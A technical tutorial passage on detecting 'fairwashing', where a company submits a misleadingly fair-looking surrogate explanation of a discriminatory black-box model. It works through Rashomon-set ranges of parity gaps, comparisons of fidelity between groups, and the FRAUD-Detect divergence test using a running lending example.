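At 88% fidelity, the gap now ranges from 0.12 to 0.24 instead of from −0.04 to 0.44. An honest lender who cares only about fidelity sends the rule with a gap of 0.18. A dishonest one can send the rule about income and lose only one point of fidelity, but no rule of this kind hides the whole gap at an acceptable fidelity. The range depends as much on which surrogates the lender may use as on how faithful they must be.

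### Finding the two ends

Listing every rule works for two yes-or-no facts, but not for a logistic regression, which has infinitely many possible weights, or for rule lists built from hundreds of conditions. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) gives a method that finds the ends of the range directly. The method was developed for models that predict real outcomes, such as whether a borrower will default, but it works the same way when the labels are a black box's decisions.

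The method looks for the model with the smallest gap among those whose loss stays within a limit $v$:

$$\text{minimise } \Delta_I \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(I) \le v.$$

The auditor minimises the gap subject to a limit on the loss, whereas the company's fairwashing problem is to maximise fidelity subject to a limit on the gap. Minimising $-\Delta_I$ under the same loss limit gives the largest gap.

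The method replaces this problem with a sequence of ordinary classification problems in which some mistakes count for more than others. It first merges the goal and the limit into one quantity, $\Delta_I + \mu L(I)$, where $\mu$ is the price of disagreeing with the black box. Take the loss to be the share of disagreements. With $N$ people in total and $n_g$ in a person's group, contradicting the black box about that person then adds

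$$\frac{\mu}{N} - \frac{1}{n_g} \;\text{ if the mistake narrows the gap,} \qquad \frac{\mu}{N} + \frac{1}{n_g} \;\text{ if it widens the gap.}$$

In the running example, these penalties are proportional to $\mu - 2$ and $\mu + 2$. A standard program for fitting trees or regressions can accept them as weights, one for each person. If a penalty is negative, the program treats the opposite decision as correct. The search starts with some value of $\mu$, fits a model, and checks its loss. It raises $\mu$ if the loss is above the limit, lowers $\mu$ if the loss is below the limit, and then fits again.

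Low-income homeowners show how the weights work. Approving all of them contradicts the black box on 25 people in group 0, which widens the gap, and 15 in group 1, which narrows it. Rejecting all of them contradicts it on 35 people in group 0, which narrows the gap, and 15 in group 1, which widens it. With a base penalty of 10, each contradiction that narrows the gap is penalized 8 and each that widens it 12. The total penalty is then 420 for approval and 460 for rejection, so the program approves them, which gives the honest rule. With a base penalty of 4, the individual penalties fall to 2 and 6, and the totals to 180 for approval and 160 for rejection, so the program switches to the income rule, with its gap of 0.12.

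The search can also return a random mixture of models. With a loss limit of 11.5%, no single rule in the example improves on the honest one, but choosing between the honest rule and the income rule by coin toss for each applicant meets the limit on average, with an expected gap of 0.15. A company is unlikely to present such a mixture as its explanation, so an auditor should check that a single readable surrogate comes close to the reported end of the range.

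The problem of selective labels, which Coston and colleagues address, largely disappears here. A bank learns whether people repaid only if it gave them loans, so it lacks the true outcome for everyone it rejected. An auditor of a surrogate uses the black box's decisions as labels, and every complainant has received a decision.

### The experiment on fairwashed surrogates

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* used this method to measure how much fairness varies among faithful surrogates. The researchers used logistic regressions to explain a neural network on Adult Income, where the network's parity gap was 0.16, and on COMPAS, where it was 0.28. They computed the range of the surrogates' parity gaps at fidelity levels from 70% to 98%. The range was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS.

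They conclude that fairwashing is easier on Adult Income, which agrees with the smaller loss of fidelity they measured there. They don't say why the ranges differ. One plausible reason is that a logistic regression has more freedom on Adult Income, where it had 40 yes-or-no inputs, than on COMPAS, where it had 11.

The researchers first fitted fairwashed surrogates with parity gaps capped at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10. They then used each surrogate's loss as a limit and searched for the smallest and largest gaps among all logistic regressions whose loss was no higher. Each range therefore had to reach down at least as far as the gap of the surrogate that set its limit, unless the search failed to find a gap that small. The procedure guarantees that a fair surrogate exists at each limit, so the experiment's new information is how far the range extends beyond that surrogate's gap and how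 high fidelity can be before no fair surrogates remain.

The researchers also minimised the signed gap rather than its absolute value, so the lower end of such a range can be below zero, where a surrogate favours the group that the black box disadvantages. A company that wants to look fair would choose a surrogate with a gap near zero, like the fairwashed one in the running example. "The fair end" here therefore means the part of the range with gaps close to zero, which need not be the very end.

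### Exact ranges and smaller models

The method of Coston and colleagues usually minimises a loss that is easier to handle than a count of disagreements. For a logistic regression, this is the logistic loss, which grows with the model's confidence in its mistakes. A surrogate that disagrees with the black box about very few people, but with high confidence, can have a high logistic loss, so the search may exclude it despite its fidelity. Langlade and colleagues point out that methods of this type tend to underestimate the Rashomon set and the range of fairness within it. An auditor who relied on such a range might underestimate how much choice a company had among faithful surrogates.

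Their own method counts mistakes directly and finds both ends of the range exactly, without listing the models. It expresses model fitting as a mathematical program, a set of equations and inequalities whose unknowns, such as the weights, a general-purpose solver can find. The solver first finds the lowest possible number of mistakes. It then minimises or maximises the parity gap while keeping the number of mistakes close to that minimum and the size of the model below a limit. Each person has a variable that equals 1 if the model is wrong about them and 0 otherwise. Minimising mistakes keeps this variable at 0 whenever the model is right. In the search for an extreme gap, however, recording a false mistake could improve the result by changing the count of approvals, so the researchers added a constraint that forces the variable to 0 whenever the model is right.

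They tested this on Adult Income, Default Credit and COMPAS, using the true outcomes as labels. They used two kinds of model: scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for a person's attributes and compare the total with a threshold, and decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that their branches can rejoin. The table gives their average results on Default Credit, where a negative gap means the model predicts default more often for women. The loss limit is 1% or 20% of the way from the best model's loss to the loss of a trivial model that predicts the more common outcome for everyone.

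| Kind of model | Size limit | Range of gaps, 1% limit | Range of gaps, 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring system | 15 coefficients | −0.160 to 0.059 | −0.236 to 0.137 |
| Scoring system | 9 coefficients | no model qualifies | −0.176 to 0.053 |
| Decision diagram | 7 nodes | −0.279 to 0.193 | −0.330 to 0.244 |
| Decision diagram | 4 nodes | −0.272 to 0.181 | −0.312 to 0.215 |

The kind of model affected the range more than its size did. At the 1% limit, the range was about twice as wide for decision diagrams with 7 nodes as for scoring systems with 15 coefficients. Each node in these diagrams weighs several attributes at once, so a diagram with four nodes is far more flexible, and harder to read, than its size suggests. An auditor who limited a surrogate to four nodes without specifying what a node may contain would hardly restrict the company.

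On COMPAS, small model size had a stronger effect. Scoring systems with five coefficients had a gap of at least 0.187 even at the 20% limit, so all of them predicted reoffending more often for African Americans. If surrogates of a black box had a similar minimum gap, a company could not use that format to eliminate it.

These numbers do not carry over directly to surrogates, because true outcomes are much harder to predict than a black box's decisions. The black boxes in the fairwashing experiments predicted reoffending on COMPAS with 67 to 68% accuracy, while honest logistic regressions agreed with those black boxes on 93 to 94% of people. There are more mistakes to distribute between the groups when a model is wrong about a third of people than when a surrogate is wrong about one in fifteen, so ranges for surrogates should usually be narrower. Langlade and colleagues also fitted their models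 to only 500 people at a time and averaged the results over five random splits. The ends of the ranges varied a good deal between splits, with standard deviations of up to 0.14.

The exact calculation was feasible because the samples were small. Even so, the researchers limited each run to an hour of computing time and sometimes had to restart it, up to five times. Auditing a complaint by a few hundred people would involve a calculation of similar size. For tens of thousands of people, an auditor would probably have to use the approximate method.

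### Estimating how much a company could hide

A regulator can calculate the range before any company submits a surrogate, using a sample of the black box's decisions, a kind of surrogate and a minimum fidelity. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* argues that if every surrogate that meets this minimum has a gap close to the black box's own, fairwashing will fail because the company has no much fairer surrogate to choose. If the range extends to zero, the company could hide the black box's entire gap, so a high fidelity score should not reassure anyone.

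The regulator can use this calculation to set its requirements. In the example with income and home ownership, requiring 89% fidelity leaves only the honest rule, while requiring 88% lets the lender choose among three, with gaps as low as 0.12. The regulator couldn't tell from the thresholds alone that one percentage point matters so much. It could also prescribe the kind of surrogate, since a company free to choose might pick whichever kind has the fairest members.

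Even a narrow range of surrogates can still misrepresent how much the black box discriminates. If the only surrogate that qualifies has a gap of 0.12 and the black box has a gap of 0.20, the company cannot pick a fairer-looking surrogate, but its explanation still understates the gap by 0.08. A regulator should therefore check where the range lies relative to the black box's gap, as well as how wide it is.

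The estimate measures how much a company could fairwash, and it is the same whether or not the company is honest. Adult Income allows more fairwashing than COMPAS, but that is no reason to suspect any particular surrogate on Adult Income.

### Placing a submitted surrogate in the range

After a company submits a surrogate, the auditor can compute its fidelity, find the range of gaps among surrogates with at least that fidelity, and see where the submitted surrogate's gap falls in that range. If the lender submits the income rule, the auditor can see that its gap of 0.12 is the smallest of any rule with at least 88% fidelity, and that another rule has higher fidelity and a gap closer to that of the lender's model.

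This is suspicious because searching only for fidelity doesn't favor small gaps, while fairwashing selects for them. An honest surrogate could fall anywhere in the range, depending on chance features of the data. The lender accepted one point less fidelity for an explanation that shows a third less discrimination than the honest rule would.

In other fairness audits, the suspicious models are the unusually unfair ones. Coston and colleagues compared COMPAS, the commercial score used in American courts to predict reoffending, with the range of models that predict about as well, and found that some of them had smaller racial disparities. The makers of COMPAS could therefore have reduced the disparity with about the same accuracy. A company accused of discrimination may plead business necessity, but Langlade and colleagues note that it then has to show that no less discriminatory policy would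 have served its purpose. When a model makes decisions, the company ought to use one from the fair end of the range. A surrogate, however, is supposed to describe the model that makes the decisions, so an unusually fair surrogate may be an inaccurate description.

An honest surrogate can also fall at the fair end of the range. Suppose the black box had rejected ten more low-income homeowners, five from each group. Its parity gap would still be 0.20, but the income rule would become the most faithful, with 89% fidelity and a gap of 0.12. An honest lender would then send the same rule that looked suspicious before. Imperfect surrogates also tend to narrow the gap even when nobody chooses them for fairness, as the honest surrogate in the running example does. Even with the original figures, the lender could say that it preferred one condition to two and thought the simplicity worth a point of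 fidelity, which is a sensible reason but one that a dishonest lender could also give.

A surrogate at the fair end of the range is weaker evidence of fairwashing the more often honest surrogates also land there. If one company in twenty fairwashed and always submitted a surrogate from the fair end, while honest companies did so one time in ten, then 1,000 submissions would include 50 fairwashed and 95 honest surrogates at that end. About a third of them would be fairwashed, which is enough to justify an investigation but not a finding of guilt.

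The range alone can't supply that one-in-ten figure, because it doesn't show how many models lie near each end. Thousands of rule lists might have gaps around 0.18, and only one a gap of 0.05. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) examines whether an arbitrary choice among equally good decision-making models is fair enough, or whether developers must deliberately look for fairness. It provides efficient ways to sample models from the Rashomon set and to find the fairest ones. With such a sample, an auditor could see whether a surrogate's gap is common or rare among equally faithful surrogates. The sample would still only approximate how honest companies behave, because they send the best surrogate they can find, not a random member of the set.

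A surrogate's position in the middle of the range is weak evidence of honesty, because a company that expects this check can choose to hide less of the model's unfairness and submit a surrogate with a less extreme gap. Researchers have used the same range calculation to test FRAUD-Detect, a later method that compares the surrogate's errors between groups.

### What the auditor has to know

The auditor needs only the complainants' attributes and decisions. Coston and colleagues stress that this kind of audit requires only the average loss of the model under examination, not access to the model itself, and the auditor can calculate a surrogate's average loss from the same data.

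The kind of surrogate is harder to establish. "A rule list" is not precise enough, because the range depends on the maximum number of rules, the attributes they may use, and the cut-off points for income or age. A company can choose these details after seeing how they affect the range. If the lender in the example says it considered only rules with a single condition, the more faithful rule is excluded from the comparison. The income rule and the homeowner rule then tie at 88%, and the lender appears to have picked one of two equally good explanations. The auditor can insist on a wider class, but might then compare the lender's surrogate with models that an honest lender would never have considered.

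The tolerance is also a judgement. The income rule is at the fair end of the range if the minimum fidelity is 88%, but is excluded if the minimum is 89%. The auditor can avoid choosing a number by using the submitted surrogate's own fidelity as the minimum. This shows how the surrogate's gap compares with those of surrogates at least as faithful, but not whether the company accepted low fidelity to have more surrogates to choose from. The auditor should therefore also fit the most faithful surrogate of the same kind and compare it with the submitted one.

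### Attacks on feature-importance explanations

Research on Rashomon sets has also produced a test for a different kind of fairwashing, which affects tools such as LIME and SHAP. These tools score how much each attribute contributed to a single decision by altering a person's data in many ways and measuring how the model's output changes. Many of the altered records describe people who could not plausibly exist.

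Slack and co-authors devised an attack on LIME and SHAP in which a company builds a model that discriminates against real applicants but not on records that look artificial. LIME and SHAP base their explanations mostly on the model's outputs for artificial records, so they report a harmless attribute as the most important. The explanation tool works as designed, but the company has tampered with the black box.

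*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) replicated the attack to test whether scores of explanation quality could detect it. The paper's score, AXE, takes the attributes that an explanation identifies as most important and finds the real people most similar to the person in question on those attributes alone. It then checks whether the model's decisions about those people predict its decision about that person. AXE uses no artificial records, so the model's behaviour on them cannot affect the score.

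The researchers built ten manipulated models that decided by gender or race alone, using the COMPAS dataset and data on German credit applicants and crime in American communities. For each model, they wrote one set of explanations that ranked the protected attribute as most important and others that ranked a harmless decoy first. AXE scored the true explanations higher for all ten models, at 0.955 to 1 against 0.680 to 0.765 for the decoys. A score that measures how much the output changes when the "important" attributes change failed for three models, and one that does the same for the "unimportant" attributes failed for seven. Both rely on altered records, so the attack can distort these scores as well as the output of the explanation tools they are meant to check.

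The models were an easy test for AXE because a single attribute determined every decision, and knowing that attribute was enough to predict nearly all of them. A real lender's model would combine many attributes, some of them correlated with gender or race, and the difference between a true and a false explanation would probably be smaller. Explanations can also differ because of the tool rather than the models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) found that when SHAP ranked different attributes highest for two equally accurate models of house prices or wine quality, the models usually did not differ in the way this implied.

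AXE evaluates feature importance for individual decisions, so it doesn't apply to a global surrogate, which gives decisions but no importance scores. An auditor could take the attributes in the surrogate's rules and test how well they predict the black box's decisions, but a fairwashed surrogate might do well on that test. In the example, income predicts the lender's decisions almost as well as income and home ownership together, yet the income rule hides part of the gap.

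## Comparing fidelity between groups

A surrogate that agrees with the black box on 88% of all applicants may agree much more often for one group than for another. Fairwashing could cause this difference, because a company hides a parity gap by changing the surrogate's decisions according to group. In the running example, the surrogate that hides the gap only by rejecting 100 more people in group 0 has an overall fidelity of 90%, but it agrees with the black box on 80% of group 0 and 100% of group 1. An auditor can detect this without new data by computing fidelity separately for each group.

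However, this check can produce both false positives and false negatives. An honest surrogate can be far less faithful for one group than for another, and a company can hide a parity gap with a surrogate that is equally faithful for both.

### Two measures of the difference

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, introduced two measures of uneven fidelity. Write $f$ for a surrogate's overall fidelity, $f_j$ for its fidelity within group $j$, and $G$ for the number of groups. Then

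$$\text{largest shortfall} = \max_j\,(f - f_j), \qquad \text{mean difference} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{j<k} |f_j - f_k|.$$

The largest shortfall measures how far the overall score overstates the surrogate's fidelity for the worst-served group. The mean difference averages over all pairs of groups, so it can be small even when fidelity is much lower for one group. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the black box on 70% of a group that makes up 5% of the population, and on 90% of each of four other groups. The largest shortfall is 19 percentage points, but the mean difference is only 8 points.

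With two groups, the shortfall of group 0 is $f - f_0 = w_1(f_1 - f_0)$, where $w_1$ is group 1's share of the population. The shortfall therefore looks small when the group with lower fidelity is the larger one. In one of the researchers' experiments on Adult Income, a decision tree was 4.5 points less faithful for men than for women. Men make up about two-thirds of that dataset, so the largest shortfall was only 1.5 points. An auditor comparing only two groups should report the plain difference in fidelity.

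### Large gaps in honest surrogates

Balagopalan and colleagues applied these measures to surrogates fitted without any fairness constraint. They used four datasets: Adult Income, COMPAS, records of 20,427 American law students (to predict who will pass the bar exam) and records of 21,139 intensive-care patients (to predict who will die in intensive care). For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network as black boxes on half of the data, fitted surrogates on another 30% and measured fidelity on a held-out 10%.

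They tried both a sparse decision tree and a generalised additive model as the global surrogate. The additive model fits a separate curve for each attribute and adds up the results, so a reader can see what each attribute contributes. None of the models had access to the sensitive attribute.

The table gives averages over five runs, in percentage points. In each cell, the first figure is for surrogates of the logistic regression and the second for surrogates of the neural network.

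| Dataset and groups | Surrogate | Largest shortfall | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, sex | Additive model | 0.1 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 2.4 |
| Adult Income, sex | Tree | 1.5 / 1.1 | 4.5 / 3.4 |
| Law students, five racial groups | Additive model | 0.9 / 13.5 | 0.6 / 7.3 |
| Law students, five racial groups | Tree | 3.7 / 11.5 | 2.8 / 7.4 |
| Intensive care, sex | Additive model | 0.5 / 1.2 | 0.9 / 2.2 |
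| Intensive care, sex | Tree | 0.6 / 1.1 | 1.2 / 2.0 |
| COMPAS, two racial groups | Additive model | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.6 |
| COMPAS, two racial groups | Tree | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.1 / 2.3 |

The largest shortfall ranged from 0 to 13.5 points, and the two highest values both came from the neural network trained on data about law students. An auditor who rejected any surrogate with a shortfall above 5 points would have rejected only these two, although every surrogate in the table was honest. The researchers also found that trees tended to have larger gaps when they used fewer attributes, so a company that keeps its surrogate short enough to read may have larger gaps than those in the table.

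Chance probably accounts for part of the result on law students. The test set contained about 2,000 people in five groups of very unequal size, and the largest of five noisy shortfalls tends to exceed the true largest shortfall. The researchers limited this effect by averaging each group's fidelity over the runs before taking the maximum.

They also tried to remove the gaps by repeating examples from the smaller groups until the black box had equally many training examples from each group. On the law students, the neural network's largest shortfall rose from 13.5 to 14.4 points for the additive model and from 11.5 to 17.4 points for the tree. Balancing the data used to fit the trees also helped little in most cases, and it substantially widened the gap for the logistic regression on intensive-care patients. The majority group had the least faithful explanation in 7 of the 16 combinations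 of dataset, black box and surrogate.

### Where the gaps come from

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) looked for causes of differences in fidelity between groups. They simulated 20,000 people so that they could control how the groups differed. They explained the black-box models with LIME, whose local explanations are small linear models, so their results apply to global surrogates only by analogy.

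A shortage of training data about one group had little effect on the difference in fidelity between groups. The difference never exceeded 1.6 points when the researchers varied the disadvantaged group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%, or when they withheld an attribute that affected the outcome. But it reached 4.5 points when the training data excluded members of the disadvantaged group with low values of one attribute.

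The difference in fidelity was by far the largest, at 27.6 points, for a neural network without access to group membership when the same attribute predicted the outcome differently in the two groups (concept shift). With access, the network's difference was 5.9 points. For logistic regressions, it stayed below 1 point with or without access. A likely reason is that a person's group can largely be inferred from the other attributes in this simulation. A flexible network can use them to learn a different rule for each group, but the resulting boundary between approvals and rejections bends sharply, so a linear explanation fits it badly. A logistic regression's boundary can't bend like this, so a linear explanation can easily imitate it for both groups.

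If the same holds for global surrogates, even an honest lender will struggle to describe its black box with one short rule list if the black box treats equal incomes differently for men and women. A large fidelity gap might then indicate an unfair black box rather than a fairwashed surrogate. Balagopalan and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they trained the law-school network to be fairer, its parity gap fell from 14% to 9%, and the mean difference in the tree's fidelity between groups fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But the link is loose, since the black boxes on COMPAS had parity gaps of 22% and the fidelity of their surrogates differed by at most 2.3 points between groups.

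Results on real data also did not fully match the simulations. On Adult Income, Mhasawade and colleagues found that leaving gender out of the black box's inputs slightly reduced the fidelity gap, whereas leaving out group membership greatly increased it in the simulation of concept shift.

Later work found that explanation quality also differs between groups in language models. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) compared local explanations for sentences about men and women, using five models and six explanation methods. Some sentences came in pairs differing only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". When the researchers trained two of the models from scratch on these pairs alone, so that the data favoured neither gender, more than 80% of their comparisons still showed a statistically significant difference. This agrees with the 2022 finding that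 balanced training data do not remove the gaps, although the explanations in the 2025 study score individual words rather than imitating a whole model.

A surrogate may also be less faithful for some people because they differ from the people the company used to fit it. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network on Californian housing data and fitted a linear surrogate to it, using only the middle 80% of homes by income. Because the network predicts a number, not a yes-or-no decision, Eshbaugh measured fidelity by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. $R^2$ was about 0.65 for both the middle of the range and the richest tenth, but only 0.289 for the poorest tenth.

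Eshbaugh concludes that the network behaves less linearly at low incomes. $R^2$ also falls when the predictions within a group vary little, even if the surrogate's errors stay the same size, so the score alone doesn't show how much worse the errors were. But the surrogate was fitted in good faith, and an auditor who compared income groups would still have found a large gap. An honest lender that fits its surrogate to middle-income complainants could show a similar gap when the auditor tests it on poorer applicants.

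### Equal fidelity, opposite errors

The fairwashed surrogate in the running example is 88% faithful to both groups, so it scores zero on both of the measures above, yet it hides the entire parity gap. Most of its errors in group 0 turn approvals into rejections, and most in group 1 turn rejections into approvals, but an error in either direction counts as one disagreement in the fidelity score. To tell the two kinds of error apart, an auditor has to compare the groups' T and F rates, as FRAUD-Detect does.

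The test does worse in the example with rules about income and home ownership. The honest rule approves everyone who has a high income or owns a home, and its fidelity is 90% in group 0 and 88% in group 1. The income rule, which hides more of the parity gap, has a fidelity of 88% in both groups. An auditor who required equal fidelity would reject the honest rule and accept the misleading income rule, even though it has lower fidelity in group 0 and no higher fidelity in group 1.

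Balagopalan and colleagues anticipate this kind of trade-off and suggest that it may be better to choose the surrogate with the highest fidelity for its worst-served group than to insist on equal fidelity across groups. The two rules tie at 88% by that standard, so the auditor would still have no reason to prefer the honest one.

Requiring equal fidelity limits fairwashing when one group is small. The shares of each group on which the surrogate and the black box disagree must add up to at least the hidden amount $g$. If the shares are equal, each must be at least $g/2$, so overall fidelity can't exceed $1 - g/2$. With a gap of 0.20 and a minority of 10%, the requirement lowers the highest possible fidelity for a surrogate that shows no gap from 98% to 90%. For groups of equal size, the limit is 90% even without the requirement. The lender in the running example can reach it with a surrogate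 that rejects 50 people the black box approved in group 0 and approves 50 people it rejected in group 1.

Balagopalan and colleagues also prove a theorem about errors that keep their sign. Count a disagreement as $+1$ if the surrogate approves someone the black box rejected, and as $-1$ if it rejects someone the black box approved. The difference between the two groups' average errors then equals the change in the parity gap:

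$$\Delta_I - \Delta_B = E[\,I - B \mid A = 0\,] - E[\,I - B \mid A = 1\,].$$

For the fairwashed surrogate, the average signed error is $-0.10$ in group 0 and $+0.10$ in group 1, and the difference of $-0.20$ is exactly the disparity the lender hid. For the honest surrogate, the averages are $-0.024$ and $+0.024$, a difference of $-0.048$. Signed errors therefore expose the fairwashed surrogate where fidelity does not, but the auditor learns no more from them than from the difference between the model's parity gap and the surrogate's.

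The 2022 experiments provide values from honest surrogates for comparison. The difference in average signed error between groups was between 0.1 and 4.9 points across all datasets, and at most 1.1 points on Adult Income. A surrogate that halved the black boxes' parity gaps on Adult Income would have a difference of 8 or 9 points, well above the honest values. However, these honest surrogates were mostly very faithful, and a cruder one may understate the gap by more, as the honest surrogate in the running example does. The theorem also covers predicted probabilities, and if the researchers computed their figures from those, the differences in actual decisions could be larger.

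### Searching many small groups

A surrogate may agree with the black box equally often for men and women but much less often for young women who rent. Such gaps are likely because a readable surrogate's errors cluster among people who fit the same rule. An auditor could look for such groups by computing fidelity for every combination of a few traits, or by fitting a decision tree that predicts where the surrogate and the black box disagree.

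In the example with two attributes, this search finds subgroups where the income rule has low fidelity. The rule rejects all 90 low-income homeowners, although the black box approved 50 of them, so its fidelity is 44% for these applicants and 42% for the 60 of them in group 0. But the honest rule also has low fidelity in places. It approves all 60 high-income tenants in group 1, and the black box rejected half of them, so its fidelity there is 50%. In samples of 60 people, each of these percentages has a standard error of more than 6 points, so an auditor couldn't reliably tell the two rules apart by the fidelity of their worst subgroup.

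The more subgroups an auditor examines, the more of them will appear to have low fidelity by chance. With ten yes-or-no attributes, one, two or three conditions can define 1,160 subgroups. If the auditor tests each at the usual 5% level, about 58 will raise a false alarm even when the surrogate is equally faithful to everyone. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, but it makes each test much less likely to detect a real difference. If a surrogate has 88% fidelity overall, the auditor should expect it to disagree with the model about 5 times in a subgroup of 40 people. In a single test, 9 disagreements would be enough to raise an alarm. With the correction it takes 15, so the auditor could not rule out chance even if the surrogate were wrong about 14 of the 40 people.

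Because many of the subgroups overlap, the tests are not independent and the correction is stricter than necessary. An auditor with enough complainants could instead search half of them for the worst subgroups and test only those few on the other half. With 40 complainants, neither approach would reveal much.

In a study of uneven explanations, Dhaini and colleagues made 5,040 comparisons at the 5% level, and 72.4% were significant. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so it can't explain the overall pattern, but some of the individual differences may still be accidental. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tests how well language models can simulate people's survey answers. Its measure of agreement with real respondents fell from 0.85 overall to 0.40 among conservatives and 0.69 in the oldest age group, but the paper calls these gaps only "suggestive" because the subgroups were small.

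An auditor is far more likely to have too few people in a subgroup than too little computing time. Popoola and Sheppard cite a result that detecting fairwashing is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case quickly. The result comes from work on attacks that make explanations put less weight on protected attributes. It concerns the worst case, and a computer can check 1,160 subgroups in moments.

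A gap that remains after the correction shows only that the surrogate is less faithful to that subgroup, which is also true of many honest surrogates. The auditor can learn more by fitting honest surrogates of the same kind to the same decisions and comparing them with the company's. If they are also less faithful to that subgroup, the cause is probably the black box or the limits of a simple model. If only the company's surrogate fails for low-income homeowners, the auditor can ask the company why.

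### A trained detector

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* suggests automating this comparison by training a classifier to detect fairwashed surrogates. The researchers suspect that these surrogates contain patterns that overall fidelity misses, such as low fidelity in specific subgroups. They argue that a classifier might learn to recognise these patterns from enough pairs of honest and fairwashed surrogates. They left testing the idea to future work, and nobody appears to have published such a detector since.

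Training examples for a detector would be easy to produce. In the 2021 experiments, the researchers fitted surrogates at 300 limits on unfairness for each combination of black box and fairness measure. However, good examples of honest surrogates are harder to get. A detector trained on the logistic regressions for Default Credit, where the fairwashed ones were more faithful than the honest ones, might learn to treat high fidelity as a sign of fairwashing.

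The detector would also have to work on companies and datasets that were not in its training data. A pattern among defendants with few prior convictions has no counterpart in a bank's data, so the detector would need general inputs, such as how widely fidelity varies across subgroups. Its developers should test it on entire datasets left out of training. Testing it on new surrogates of the black boxes used in training would overestimate its performance.

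Any such detector would fail on some surrogates. Suppose the lender in the running example, whose black box has a parity gap of 0.20, looks for the most faithful surrogate with a gap of at most 0.16. The honest surrogate already meets that limit, with a gap of 0.152, so the dishonest search returns the same surrogate. The training data would then contain the same rule list twice, once labelled honest and once labelled fairwashed.

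## FRAUD-Detect: comparing the surrogate's errors between groups

The fairwashed surrogate in the running example is equally faithful to both groups, but its errors are mostly rejections in group 0 and approvals in group 1. An auditor can find this pattern by counting the two kinds of error separately in each group. Shamsabadi and colleagues presented FRAUD-Detect in 2022 as the first method for detecting fairwashed surrogates. It turns the differences between the groups into one number and compares it with a threshold.

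An auditor could more simply subtract the surrogate's parity gap from the black box's. Shamsabadi and colleagues reject this test because an honest company's design choices can also change the gap. They instead check whether the surrogate's errors are uneven between groups. They expect uneven errors when a company fits its surrogate to look fair, but not when it fits the surrogate for fidelity alone.

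### How an auditor runs the test

The test requires only what the auditor already has: the complainants' data, the decisions they received and the surrogate.

The auditor runs the surrogate on every complainant and computes each group's T and F rates, the shares of the black box's approvals (T) and of its rejections (F) that the surrogate approves. The auditor then lists four numbers for each group $a$, the two rates and their complements:

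$$C_a = [\,T_a,\; F_a,\; 1-F_a,\; 1-T_a\,].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, reduces the two lists to a single number:

$$C_{KL} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} C_{0,k}\,\ln\frac{C_{0,k}}{C_{1,k}}.$$

If this group divergence exceeds a threshold, the auditor concludes that the company fairwashed its surrogate.

The four numbers in each list add up to 2, so they don't form a single probability distribution. They form two, one for the people the black box approved and one for the people it rejected. Grouping the terms accordingly gives

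$$C_{KL} = D(T_0 \,\|\, T_1) + D(F_0 \,\|\, F_1), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Each $D$ is an ordinary divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, so it is zero if the two rates are equal and positive otherwise. The two terms have equal weight, however many people each one covers. If a black box approves 3% of applicants, the first term depends only on that 3%.

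The group divergence is therefore zero only if the groups have equal T rates and equal F rates. This is equalized odds with the black box's decisions in place of the true outcomes. Using a suspect model's decisions as the standard is more defensible in FRAUD-Detect because the auditor is checking how well the surrogate copies them. They would be a poor standard for measuring the model's own fairness.

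The suing set must contain approved and rejected people from both groups. This is a serious restriction because people who got their loans seldom complain. If 40 rejected women bring a complaint, the auditor can compute the F rate for women, but not their T rate or either rate for men.

### The score in the running example

The honest surrogate has a T rate of 0.88 and an F rate of 0.12 in both groups, so its group divergence is zero. The fairwashed surrogate has a T rate of 245/300 = 0.817 in group 0 and 195/200 = 0.975 in group 1. Its F rates are 5/200 = 0.025 and 55/300 = 0.183. The two parts of its score are

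$$D(T_0\,\|\,T_1) = 0.817\ln\frac{0.817}{0.975} + 0.183\ln\frac{0.183}{0.025} \approx 0.22,$$

$$D(F_0\,\|\,F_1) = 0.025\ln\frac{0.025}{0.183} + 0.975\ln\frac{0.975}{0.817} \approx 0.12,$$

which add up to about 0.34. FRAUD-Detect thus separates two surrogates that have the same fidelity overall and within each group.

Some statistical software rescales each list to add up to 1 before computing the divergence, which halves the score to 0.17. The paper's formula doesn't specify whether to rescale, so an auditor who uses a published threshold should check how the researchers computed the divergence.

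Shamsabadi and colleagues also tried a shorter version of the test that compares only $[T_0, F_0]$ with $[T_1, F_1]$, and they report similar results. This version needs rescaling, because without it the fairwashed surrogate would get a meaningless score of −0.19. But rescaling hides some differences that the full version detects. For example, a surrogate with rates of 0.8 and 0.2 in one group and 0.4 and 0.1 in the other would score zero, although it approves people half as often in the second group.

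A rate of exactly 0 or 1 can make the score infinite. The surrogate that rejects 100 of the people the black box approved in group 0 and copies every other decision has a T rate of 0.667 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, so the formula divides 0.333 by zero. If the group numbers were swapped, the same surrogate would score $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41. Shamsabadi and colleagues got infinite scores on Adult Income when they fairwashed logistic regressions heavily and some rates in the minority group fell to zero.

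An honest surrogate can also get an infinite score by chance when the suing set is small. Suppose the set has 20 people from each group, and the black box approved 12 in group 0 and 8 in group 1. If an honest surrogate has a 12% chance of contradicting the black box about each person, independently of the others, its score will be infinite about 38% of the time. Adding 0.5 to each count before computing the rates, a common statistical correction, keeps the score finite.

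Chance also raises the score when no rate is zero. For an honest surrogate with equal underlying rates, the expected score is roughly half the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts:

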